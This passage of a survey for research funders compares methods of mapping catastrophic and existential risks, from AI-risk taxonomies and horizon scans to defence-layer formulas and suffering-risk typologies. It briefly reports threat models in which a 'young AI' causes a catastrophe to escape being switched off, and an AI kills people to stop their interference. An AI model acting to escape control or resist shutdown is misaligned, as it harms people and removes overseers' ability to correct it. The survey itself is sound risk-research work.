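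The new risks that Turchin and Denkenberger claim to have found came mainly from adding a stage to one axis. This stage is "young AI", which is slightly more capable than humans and already improving itself, but which its owners could still switch off or a rival could still beat. They argue that under these threats a benevolent AI and a hostile one would behave almost identically, because neither would have had time to pursue its final goals. Either might cause a catastrophe to escape or to stop competitors. Safety researchers who consider only a mature AI's final goals could miss this risk.

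How new these risks are is debatable. Turchin and Denkenberger call their scenarios "new or underexplored" and credit earlier writers with several of the stages within young AI. They also list what they call orphaned risks, which somebody once described but which have dropped out of current discussion. The grid helped by making them look closely at a neglected period. That is a good reason to build one, but it falls well short of prediction, and nobody could confirm an extinction scenario by waiting for it to happen.

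### Reviewing published lists

A team can rely less on one person's imagination by collecting the lists that many authors have published, which is how the MIT AI Risk Repository was made. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that people discussing AI risks often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

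The team registered its plan in April 2024 and then searched an academic database and seven preprint servers. It looked for works in English that combined terms for AI, terms for risk or harm, and words such as "framework" and "taxonomy". With citation searches and expert suggestions, this produced 17,288 separate records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after a run of irrelevant records, so they never looked at 9,343 of the records.

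This shortcut risks missing relevant papers. The team used four key papers to check the software, and one of them was ranked several thousand places down the queue, apparently because of a bug. When the screeners switched to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two records. The check exposed this problem, but it could only detect misranked papers that the team already knew about.

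The team read 91 documents in full, of which 43 qualified. Experts' recommendations added another 31 by December 2025, for a total of 74. The database search found only 21 of these. The rest came from reference lists, citing works and personal suggestions, partly because the team ran that search only once.

Five people then copied each risk category and subcategory into a database, keeping the original wording as far as they could. This produced 1,725 entries but fewer distinct dangers, because a broad category counts separately from its own subcategories and the same danger can appear in dozens of lists.

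Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the most suitable existing taxonomy and try to place a sample of entries in it. They look for themes among the entries that do not fit, revise the categories to include them, and repeat the process until the categories are stable. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but the starting taxonomy influences what the researchers notice. Slattery and colleagues applied the method twice, because some lists described how risks arise and others described the harm they do.

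For causes they began with a taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which asked when an AI became dangerous and whether the cause lay inside or outside it. After three rounds they had a causal taxonomy with three axes:

- **Entity:** a human caused the risk, an AI caused it, or the cause is an interaction between them or unclear.
- **Intent:** the risk is an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected result, or the source does not specify.
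- **Timing:** the risk occurs before the AI is deployed, after it is deployed, or at both stages or an unspecified time.

Each entry gets one value on each axis, which allows 27 combinations. For example, when somebody uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the entity is human, the intent is intentional and the timing is after deployment.

The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries in this way, or 86 per cent. Of the other 245, 136 contained too little information about entity, intent or timing, and the team discarded 87 because they did not meet its definition of a risk. One list, for example, had an entry called "Governance - Regulation" without explaining the danger. Slattery and colleagues also mention descriptions that were too broad, such as damage to political and economic institutions, which may explain the remaining 22.

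Even the coded entries are sometimes vague. About a fifth have "other" as their entity, which can mean that humans and AI caused the risk together or that the original author never specified a cause. The coders chose not to guess, which keeps the database faithful to its sources, but a funder who wants to know how a risk arises may have to read the original document.

The team began classifying harms with a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and covered only language models. The entries that most often didn't fit were about AI safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance. The team added these topics to create a domain taxonomy with seven domains and 24 subdomains, in which it could place 1,506 entries.

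| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Mass disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
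| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several AIs interacting |

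The average list covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 20, so anyone who copied a single list would have missed at least four. Reviewing many lists was a good way to find the small research funder's fifth candidate, the suffering of artificial minds, because only two documents included the welfare and rights of AI systems.

These counts measure what authors have written about, and authors copy from one another. About 62 per cent of the coded entries concern the time after deployment and 13 per cent the time before it. Slattery and colleagues think this imbalance deserves attention, but they say the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which their review did not cover. A separate Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds, has since built on the Repository to provide such estimates.

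A review of existing lists cannot find a danger that nobody has listed. The team narrowed this review further by excluding book chapters, theses, works in other languages, and documents about a single sector or a single category of risk. It added the last of these exclusions after registering its plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. If a paper described one new danger, the review would miss it until somebody included that danger in a general classification. *Extinction of the human species* has a similar limit for risks outside AI, since it reviews the causes considered plausible in current academic literature. Neither approach would find a danger known only to the staff of one geological institute.

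The Repository also takes much more work and money than one author's list. It has ten authors and a philanthropic grant, and the team has to keep adding to it.

### Asking a group of experts

Experts can report things that are not yet in any document. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* points out that experts can name issues too new to have search keywords. A horizon scan is an organised search for early signs of change. The best-documented examples come from conservation and bioengineering and cover opportunities as well as dangers, but someone mapping risks could use the same procedure.

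Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, asked 27 participants to consult colleagues and then submit two to five issues each. Broad topics usually score higher than specific ones because they contain more, so the organisers sent everyone an example framed at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can help or harm humanity, was too broad, and a single symposium about a pause in such research was too narrow. Changes in the regulation of one type of dual-use experiment were about right.

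After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues. They removed the names and asked every participant to score each issue from 1 to 1,000 for a combination of plausibility, novelty and likely impact. Some people use the whole of such a scale and others stay near the middle, so the organisers converted each score *x* into a standardised score:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the participant's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. Suppose one person scores three issues 100, 500 and 900, and another scores them 480, 500 and 520. The standard deviations are 400 and 20, so both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1. Without this step, the person with the wider range would have far more influence on the ranking.

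The scores reduced the list to 34 issues, including two that participants had rescued from elimination. Two or three people then looked into each issue. Most of them were not experts on it and had not suggested it, so the discussion did not depend entirely on the issue's keenest supporter. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed all the issues and scored them again in private. The final list consisted of the 20 issues with the highest scores, after a merger and a substitution.

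The scans favour novel issues, and a mapmaker should change at least that criterion, because a risk map must also include well-known risks such as nuclear war. For wide coverage, the long list of 70 would also be more useful than the final 20. The example with five levels of detail is worth copying unchanged.

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants from 13 countries, whereas the earlier group had come only from Britain and the United States. They started with 83 issues, discussed 41 and chose 20, and the results differed substantially from those of 2017. The list probably depends to some extent on who takes part, and Kemp and colleagues mention the more diverse group as one likely reason for the difference. But they had also improved the method and widened the definition of bioengineering, and the science had moved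 on. Both groups were looking for novel issues, so the second also had a reason to avoid those the first had already publicised.

Adding contributors does not necessarily make the list longer. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, 20 core participants drew on ideas from at least 369 people and began with 81 issues, about as many as the bioengineering groups did. A larger network may still help by reaching people the core group would not have thought to ask.

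There is some evidence that scans detect issues early. According to Kemp and colleagues, conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and the use of gene editing against invasive species about six years before they attracted public attention. The 2017 bioengineering list included technologies for responding quickly to pandemics, which became important when COVID-19 arrived. However, people who run scans picked out these successes afterwards, and calculating a success rate would also require a count of the issues that came to nothing.

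Group elicitation takes much expert time, and its most common weakness is that the participants have similar knowledge. Anonymous scoring reduces the influence of confident speakers but cannot add knowledge that none of the participants has. A funder with a limited budget could therefore take the familiar scenarios from published reviews and save its expert workshop for people outside the field, such as geologists, vets and power engineers. One editor could then rewrite all the entries in similar detail.

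### Unknown scenarios and dangerous ones

Any map will probably miss some scenarios, whichever method the mapmaker uses. Turchin writes that nobody can ever know whether a set of measures against specific risks covers all of them, or covers them in the right proportion. Turchin and Denkenberger think their own article probably leaves out some of the most serious AI scenarios.

One response to an incomplete list of risks is to fund general measures, such as refuges, which Turchin suggests may help even against unknown risks. A map could include an entry for unknown dangers to remind the funder of this option. But calling a measure "general" can overstate what it protects against. Turchin notes that temporary refuges on Earth would help in only a small range of catastrophes, such as medium-sized asteroid impacts and some biological disasters. They would do little against permanent tyranny and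 nothing for artificial minds that suffer.

Looking harder for missing scenarios can be dangerous, because a detailed description of a new way to kill everyone could help someone who wanted to do it. Turchin asked readers to tell him what his extinction map lacked, but to send dangerous ideas privately. He asked them to say only that an idea existed if even mentioning it would make extinction more likely. He also refused to offer prizes for additions, because prizes might encourage people to be too creative.

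He had offered prizes for improvements to an earlier map of ways to prevent catastrophes, and public suggestions added 21 ideas to it. He may therefore have missed some useful entries by refusing to offer prizes for the extinction map. The difference still makes sense, since a poor idea for prevention mostly wastes time, while a good idea for an attack might be used. This argument is weaker for natural hazards that nobody can trigger, so a mapmaker could safely offer a prize for an overlooked effect of supervolcanic eruptions.

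Turchin and Denkenberger went further and left out some possible targets of malicious AI software to avoid giving terrorists ideas. They tell readers that the list is deliberately incomplete, but readers cannot know where the gaps are. An empty space may now mean that a scenario is contradictory, that it was overlooked or that it was withheld. In most cases a mapmaker can avoid this problem by describing the danger more broadly. A funder choosing between research programmes needs to know that an engineered pandemic is possible and which experts could work on it, but not which virus an attacker would choose.

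Treating scenarios that are already public as safe to include is a reasonable starting point, but collecting and sorting scattered ideas makes them easier to use. Turchin felt able to write about the drilling machine partly because a film had used a similar idea, and the MIT team copied only risks that others had published. Expert groups have to take more care, because their purpose is to bring out ideas that are not yet public. Wintle and colleagues circulated all 70 summaries to every participant, which suited their subject. If the subject were human extinction, the organisers would need someone they trusted to read each submission before anyone else saw it.

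## Sorting risks by cause, spread and failed defences

The most common way to sort scenarios is by cause, most often into natural and human-made risks. Aird leaves this division out of *Collection of ways of classifying existential risk pathways/mechanisms* because it is so well established that readers hardly need sources for it. The division is a reasonable starting point, but it gives little information about how a catastrophe grows or what could stop it. Three schemes published between 2018 and 2020 sort scenarios by those properties.

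### Natural and human-made risks

Natural hazards such as large asteroids and super-eruptions have threatened people for as long as the species has existed. Avin and colleagues give the examples of an object 10 kilometres across and an eruption that throws out 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash. Geologists can look for traces of earlier events of this kind, whereas engineered pandemics have no past cases to study.

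The division also gives a rough idea of which risks are more dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*, as summarised by Sundaram and Mani, separates exogenous risks, such as volcanoes, space weather and asteroids, from endogenous risks, which depend on human activity. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers the exogenous risks unlikely to end humanity. He is less certain about climate change, biological agents, nuclear war, AI and technologies that do not exist yet, and he thinks these warrant work on prevention and mitigation. A funder could reasonably use this division to direct most of its money to human-made risks.

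The division works less well for individual scenarios. A virus can pass from a wild animal to a person without anyone intending it, but Avin and colleagues point out that population growth and rising demand for resources have made natural pandemics more likely. Air travel then helps the virus to spread. Similarly, a tsunami triggered the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, but the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting nuclear power. A map with one column for natural disasters and another for human-made ones has to leave out either the tsunami or the regulators' dual role.

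Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that any explanation of how a natural risk leads to disaster has to include why people failed to prevent it. For an asteroid impact, that includes governments' decisions about whether to pay for telescopes that could find the asteroid in time. The argument covers most of the hazards a funder would consider, but not every natural hazard, since no known technology could stop a gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from space.

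The response to a natural disaster also affects how many people die. Cremer and Kemp, in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, cite a study which found that deaths were higher where governments used more emergency powers, after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more powers when things are already going badly, but it would be surprising if the response made no difference.

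Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat natural risks as one class and divide human-made risks into six, based on how many people it takes to create the risk and whether those people foresee or intend the harm.

| | Harm not foreseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few people** | Unseen risk: a new technology has an effect its makers did not suspect | Accident risk: an engineered pathogen escapes despite safety precautions | Malicious risk: terrorists release an engineered virus |
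| **Many people** | Latent risk: a widely used product turns out to be deadly | Commons risk: countries fail to act together on global warming | Conflict risk: war or genocide |

They put the boundary between few and many at around 100,000 to a million people. The boundary is vague, but most plausible risks fall well to one side of it.

This table is more useful for planning research than the simple division because each class calls for a different kind of prevention. A funder worried about unseen risks could pay for horizon scanning, while one worried about accidents could fund studies of how organisations run dangerous equipment safely. Commons risks call for research on cooperation between states. A risk can change class as knowledge improves. Asbestos was a latent risk, on a much smaller scale, until people learned that it damaged health. Burning fossil fuels began as a latent risk and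 became largely a commons risk once scientists understood its effect on the climate, though it could still be a latent risk if the climate is much more sensitive than they expect.

### Systems, spread and failures

Dividing risks more finely by cause still describes only how a catastrophe begins. Avin and colleagues' 2018 framework classifies scenarios on three axes: the critical systems damaged, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow this to happen.

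A critical system is any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 systems. Higher-level systems depend on lower-level ones, as a human body depends on its cells. Damage to the lower levels kills people directly. The higher levels include food supply and health care, which keep the population at its present size, and their failure can do more harm than the original disturbance.

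The idea comes partly from research on planetary boundaries, which estimates how far people can safely alter processes such as the carbon cycle. Avin and colleagues hoped that scientists would eventually set safe limits for every critical system. A map with such limits could show how close each system is to failure and which scenarios threaten it.

The failure of a system in one region is rarely a global catastrophe. If crops fail in one country, others can usually send food. Something has to carry the damage further, and Avin and colleagues sort the possibilities into three groups:

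- **Natural processes on a global scale:** winds and ocean currents can carry dust or toxins around the world, and some astronomical events are large enough to affect the whole planet directly.
- **Human networks:** air travel carries diseases, and digital networks carry attacks on hospitals, mines and power plants.
- **Replicators:** viruses, computer worms and some ideas make copies of themselves or encourage people to copy them.

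These mechanisms often work together. A virus that infects several species of fish could spread on ocean currents, and a human virus can spread through airports. Instructions for making a pathogen at home could spread online long before anyone used them.

The third axis covers human failures at four levels: individual, interpersonal, institutional and beyond any single institution. Short-term thinking can affect individuals and institutions. The conflict of interest in Japan's nuclear regulation was an institutional failure, while political disputes that stop states from sharing the cost of prevention go beyond any one institution. Avin and colleagues' approach is similar to that of the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. Avin and colleagues did not try to make this axis complete or prevent its categories from overlapping.

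An asteroid impact shows how the axes fit together. Humanity fails to deflect the asteroid, perhaps because it lacks the technology. The impact throws up dust, which the atmosphere spreads around the world. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system breaks down and people cannot find another way to feed themselves. This scenario would not become a global catastrophe if people deflected the asteroid, if the dust stayed in one region, or if people could produce enough food in the dark. Astronomers, atmospheric scientists and food scientists could therefore each work on a different part of the problem.

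Avin and colleagues combined the first two axes in a table that sorts eight scenarios by the systems they damage and how the damage spreads. The scenarios are an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised AI and a geoengineering termination shock, which is the damage that could follow if a large project to alter the climate suddenly stopped. Each scenario has a letter, which can appear in many cells. The natural pandemic's letter, for instance, appears where anatomical systems meet biological replicators, and also under human networks and under spread by air and water. Cells are grey if no scenario is likely to cause a disruption there, and darken from pink to red as the number of scenarios rises to three or more.

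A companion table uses the same grid for six ways of reducing risk:

- asteroid deflection
- more resilient digital systems
- food production without photosynthesis
- limits on human contact during a pandemic
- nuclear disarmament
- restrictions on the spread of risky technologies

The darker green a cell is, the more of these strategies would help there. A funder can compare the two tables to find cells that several scenarios reach but no strategy covers. Such a gap deserves a closer look, although it may only mean that a helpful strategy was left out of the six.

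The colours also depend on which scenarios the mapmaker chose. Avin and colleagues picked eight familiar and plausible ones, both natural and human-made. If they had entered accidental and deliberate nuclear war separately, some cells would have been darker even though the danger was the same. The number of letters in a cell can therefore suggest what to study further, but it is a poor measure of risk.

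### Blocked sunlight and research on food

The framework's best-known result is the overlap between asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars, all of which could dim sunlight for years. This overlap strengthens the case for alternative foods, which people could produce without normal sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood.

How much this overlap strengthens the case for alternative foods depends on the probability of each hazard. In an invented example, the chance of losing several years of sunlight this century is 1 per cent from nuclear war, 0.1 per cent from an eruption and 0.001 per cent from an asteroid. Nuclear war accounts for about nine tenths of the total, so a funder that had considered only nuclear war would already have seen most of the case for alternative foods. If each hazard had a 1 per cent chance, considering all three would roughly triple the expected benefit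 compared with considering one. Avin and colleagues' caution about setting priorities by overlap alone therefore matters here. They see overlap as a reason to analyse a measure across all the risks it affects, and they do not suggest giving up on asteroid deflection or nuclear disarmament.

The three hazards also differ in the damage they do. After an eruption, factories on other continents might still be working, whereas a nuclear war could destroy the power stations and transport that a new food industry would need. ALLFED's *systemic cascading and compound risks*, a page from an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters, adds that one disaster often triggers another. For example, an earthquake could cause a megatsunami that destroyed many ports, which could prevent food from reaching people.

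As well as finding foods that grow in the dark, a research programme on alternative foods should therefore study how quickly producers could expand each one, which methods would still work without electricity or foreign trade, and whether states with food would share their supplies. The last question is one for political scientists and belongs on Avin and colleagues' axis of human failures.

The framework suggests other shared problems, including how to control dangerous technologies, how to protect digital systems from error and attack, and how society would function if people had to avoid contact with one another. Governments faced the last problem two years after the paper appeared, when COVID-19 spread.

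Avin and colleagues never made a table that included the third axis. They explain that it would divide their scenarios much more finely. A natural pandemic was a single entry in their table, but an accidental release from a laboratory could involve a careless researcher, poor incentives, a shortage of staff or weak international monitoring, and each is a different problem to solve. The table would also be very large, since even with only the three groups of spread mechanisms and the four levels of failure, 45 critical systems would produce 45 × 3 × 4 = 540 cells.

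They proposed that a wider group of experts fill in this part. This is a serious gap for a funder, because the missing axis covers the human failures that research and policy are most likely to change. The published tables can help a funder find a system worth protecting, but are much less useful for deciding what kind of work would protect it.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also classify scenarios by how defences fail, but they use only three layers and consider only human extinction. They note that unprecedented harmful events happen all the time but almost none could kill everyone, and they explain this by three defences that a process would have to get past. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. "Response" here includes preparations made in advance,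 whereas the UN uses the word for emergency help during and immediately after a disaster.

Each scenario gets one class per layer. Its origin is either natural or one of the six human-made classes. Its growth class depends on whether the catastrophe is large from the start, grows through leverage (one step multiplies the damage enormously), or cascades through many smaller steps.

The classes for the final phase describe how a global catastrophe could overcome humanity's resilience. The threat might be everywhere, like a deadly toxin in the atmosphere, or people might carry it with them. Someone might hunt down the survivors. A catastrophe could also end humanity indirectly, by ruining its habitat or removing a capability it needs to survive later dangers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the scheme to five examples.

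| Scenario | Origin | Growth | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious | Cascading | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large from the start | Ruined habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Ruined habitat |
| A conventional war becomes nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Lost capability |
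| An AI system unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them interfering | Unseen | Leverage | Deliberate pursuit |

The two nuclear wars call for different research, though a list of hazards would combine them in a single entry. More reliable warning systems could prevent the war that starts with a false alarm, and alternative foods could help people survive the winter after it. Preventing the other war is a job for diplomats, and its survivors would need the knowledge and tools to rebuild. Different policies would also prevent natural and engineered pandemics, but Avin and colleagues' first two axes may not separate them, because both can damage the same systems and spread in the same way.

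The probability that a given risk causes extinction within some period is the product of three probabilities:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it occurs, and *e* is the probability that humanity dies out if the catastrophe becomes global. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Then:

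*p* = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

The risk therefore has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction. If better prevention halves *c* to 0.1, that chance also halves, to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Halving *g* or *e* instead gives the same result, so a funder should begin with the factor that is cheapest to halve.

Absolute changes can be misleading. Lowering *c* by 0.025, from 0.2 to 0.175, reduces the total by an eighth, while lowering *e* by the same amount, from 0.05 to 0.025, reduces it by half. A project that would lower a probability by 2.5 percentage points could therefore be worth four times as much in one layer as in another.

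The cheapest layer to improve can change as the work proceeds. Suppose halving *c* would cost $40 million, halving *g* $10 million and halving *e* $20 million. The funder should start with response (*g*). Once it has used the easiest measures there, halving *g* again might cost $30 million, so resilience (*e*) would be the next best choice. Halving both once would cost $30 million in total and reduce the extinction probability to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00025, a quarter of the original figure.

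This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all three layers. They note that the advice may not apply to a small budget, which could run out before the cheapest layer becomes expensive. In the example, a funder with only $10 million should put everything into response. Some layers may also be nearly impossible to improve. A large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, so *g* is close to 1 and the money should go to deflection and food.

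The formula is correct as a statement of probability, but using it to compare projects requires assuming that a change in one factor leaves the others the same. Halving *c* halves *p* only if *g* and *e* don't change. Suppose a new security measure halves *c* by stopping amateur terrorists but not skilled ones. The remaining attacks would be more dangerous on average, so *g* and *e* would rise and *p* would fall by less than half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered interactions between layers. They give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment that would make it survivable.

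A risk factor can weaken all three layers at once. A regional war might never become a global catastrophe but could still make states less willing to cooperate. If it made each probability in the example one and a half times as large, the extinction probability would be 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.075, or about 0.0034, more than three times the original figure. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened in a similar way, on a far smaller scale. A terrorist attack at one airport forced planes to divert to another, where congestion prevented them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two of them collided on the runway. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to work on specific risks, groups of risks or underlying risk factors.

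Counting only extinction also affects which layer looks best. In the example, the probability of a global catastrophe is *c* × *g* = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Halving *c* or *g* lowers it to 0.01, but halving *e* leaves it unchanged. A funder that also wants to prevent disasters from which humanity would recover therefore has an extra reason to choose prevention or response. Aird considers this scheme probably the most useful in his collection. It is also the easiest to use in a budget, provided the funder first decides which outcomes count.

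### Vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on hazards large enough to end humanity by themselves. They write existential risk as a product of the three terms that disaster researchers use:

Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Nobody has a scale for measuring these terms, so the formula can guide thinking about risk but cannot be used to calculate it. Its main implication is that preventing one spectacular hazard may leave a society just as fragile as before, so a minor shock could still start its collapse.

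A list of existential hazards could easily miss the world's dependence on uniform staple crops, because no single crop disease looks as threatening as a nuclear war. Liu and colleagues explain that globalisation encourages farmers in many countries to grow the same crops in the same way. A disease that would have been a local problem in more varied fields could then destroy harvests across the world. Even if scientists defeated that disease, the crops would still be vulnerable to the next one. Research on crop diversity could reduce the danger without anyone having to predict which disease would come. It would also have to deal with the demand from globalised diets, which Liu and colleagues think only uniform farming can meet.

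Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities and exposures into four types by how they arise. For vulnerabilities, three of the types correspond to the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention.

| Type | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Comes with human existence | People need regular food, water and air | People live on a planet with supervolcanoes |
| Passive or indirect | Nobody has deployed a defence against asteroids, although the technology exists | Industrial activity changes the climate |
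| Active or direct | Farmers around the world depend on uniform crops | Cities and farms replace natural ecosystems |
| Intentional | Intelligence services keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them | States keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent |

They further divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. The missing asteroid defence is a built vulnerability, a lack of global coordination is institutional, and distrust of the authorities, which can undermine a disaster response, is cultural. The institutional and cultural categories give lawyers and social scientists a clear role in a field where technical solutions tend to get the most attention.

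The intentional types are particularly useful because they show that people sometimes accept danger in exchange for something else. A nuclear state may keep its missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack because it believes this deters its enemies, even though the warning could be false. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans even though the city would remain unsafe. Better information about the hazard might not have changed either decision. Research on such cases should look at what people gain by accepting the danger and whether they could get it more safely.

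The categories are not always easy to apply, and two mapmakers could easily sort the same scenario differently. Liu and colleagues list centralised electricity grids as a vulnerability but suggest treating energy markets as an exposure, and they list AI under both headings.

The evidence for slow catastrophes is also limited. Liu and colleagues rely on histories of civilisations that collapsed after relatively small shocks. Those collapses were limited in extent, but Liu and colleagues argue that a collapse today could become global because societies are so closely connected. This is a good reason to study how collapse might spread, though it doesn't establish that the collapse would be permanent. They also accept that vulnerability hardly matters for some extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

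Reducing one vulnerability may create another. Liu and colleagues mention that surveillance with advanced AI could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a totalitarian government could use the same system to find and repress its opponents. The small research funder, whose candidates include both pandemics and permanent tyranny, would want to know this before paying for such a system, and a map that recorded only hazards would not show it.

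### Choosing an axis

Cremer and Kemp conclude in *An Anthology of Global Risk* that any way of categorising risks will be at least partly arbitrary. A funder can still judge whether an axis helps with its decision, and it can record a scenario on several axes if it has more than one question. Pandemics fit all the axes in this section, but permanent tyranny fits some of them badly, because a tyranny may keep its food supply and power stations running. The suffering of artificial minds fits hardly any, since these schemes deal mainly with threats to human survival and civilisation.

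The table below uses pandemics to show which research question each axis serves.

| Axis | Research question | Example for pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or human-made origin | Can researchers learn mainly from past events, or do they need to study new human activities? | How does the danger from animal viruses compare with the danger from engineered ones? |
| Number of people, foresight and intent | What kind of prevention could work? | Would safer laboratories or controls on dangerous information prevent more outbreaks? |
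| Critical system | Which systems have to keep working in several different catastrophes? | How could food and electricity supplies continue while many workers were ill? |
| Spread mechanism | Where could people interrupt the damage before it becomes global? | How much would early limits on air travel slow the disease? |
| Prevention and mitigation failure | Which people or institutions fail, and which experts understand why? | What incentives lead laboratories to neglect safety? |
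| Defence layer | At which stage is it cheapest to halve the probability of extinction? | Would a grant achieve more in laboratory safety, vaccine production or isolated refuges? |
| Vulnerability | Which weaknesses could turn a modest hazard into a catastrophe? | Where would distrust of the authorities undermine the response? |
| Exposure | Who or what is within reach of the hazard, and could that change? | Which communities could isolate themselves in time? |

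## Sorting suffering risks

Spread mechanisms and layers of defence are of little use for classifying futures in which nothing collapses and suffering is part of how things work. In *A typology of s-risks* (2018, updated 2022), Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small think tank, sorts such futures by how the suffering comes about.

### Why suffering risks are harder to map

Baumann warns that people are bad at imagining the distant future. Scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and people today may be no better at anticipating the inventions that could cause the most suffering. He offers his examples as informed guesses and thinks that together they might account for only a small fraction of the risk.

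Researchers also get very little feedback, because nobody can check a forecast about suffering on many planets in time to correct it. A virologist who misjudges an outbreak, by contrast, finds out within months. *S-risks*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists factory farming, wild animal suffering and slavery as precedents. These are precedents for how suffering comes about but not for its scale, since Baumann requires a suffering risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Even factory farming falls short of that threshold, although DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, reports that the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020. Researchers can learn from factory farming how an industry comes to tolerate suffering, but not how likely such an industry is to grow a thousandfold.

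People tend to treat a vivid example that comes easily to mind as typical, a mistake psychologists call availability bias. A funder who has read one gripping story about a tortured digital mind might overlook a dozen less dramatic possibilities. Baumann therefore outlines many scenarios briefly and examines none in depth. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves too little detail for anyone to estimate each scenario's probability.

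### Incidental, agential and natural risks

Baumann's classes are incidental, agential and natural. The table gives his subtypes and examples, except that the future example of retribution comes from DiGiovanni.

| Class | Source of the suffering | Parallel on Earth | Possible future form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Economic productivity | Factory farming | Artificial minds that learn through something like pain do much of the work |
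| Incidental | Information gain | Animal experiments | An AI system simulates minds that can feel, in order to study human psychology |
| Incidental | Entertainment | Gladiator fights and public executions | People play violent games whose characters can feel |
| Agential | Sadism | People who enjoy inflicting pain | New technology multiplies the harm a sadist can do |
| Agential | Hatred | Atrocities against people of the "wrong" religion or ethnic group | Similar atrocities on an astronomical scale |
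| Agential | Retribution | Extremely cruel criminal punishments | A dictator with lasting power punishes rule-breakers far beyond any useful purpose |
| Agential | Escalating conflict | War and terrorism | One side threatens to cause mass suffering unless the other gives in |
| Natural | No powerful agent | Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals | Similar animals live on many planets |

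Incidental suffering is a side effect of an efficient way to reach some other goal. Those responsible may be indifferent to it, or they may prefer a painless method but be unwilling to pay for one. Researchers would need to address these attitudes differently, because indifference is a problem of values, while unwillingness to pay might disappear if engineers found a cheaper painless method.

The risk to artificial workers depends largely on whether designers can make minds that work without suffering. Baumann notes that animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that negative signals may help a mind to learn. DiGiovanni adds that the risk is unlikely to materialise if designers can easily make minds that don't suffer. If it is difficult, some of those in charge may not bother. Simulations have a similar problem, because removing the suffering from a simulated history of evolution would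 make it less accurate.

In the agential class, someone causes suffering on purpose. Baumann thinks the danger is greatest when powerful people have malevolent traits such as narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. According to DiGiovanni, these traits tend to occur together, so people who want to cause suffering may also be unusually good at manipulating others and unusually keen on power. War adds to the danger by encouraging hatred and a desire for revenge.

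80,000 Hours classes harm that results from indifference to other groups as agential, whereas Baumann treats indifference as a mark of incidental risks. Baumann's version is clearer, and one way to apply it is to ask whether those responsible would accept a free method that achieved the same result without suffering. The owner of a factory farm probably would, but a sadist would not. Someone making a threat would also refuse, because the threat works only because of the suffering. Threats are therefore agential even if the person making them takes no pleasure in cruelty.

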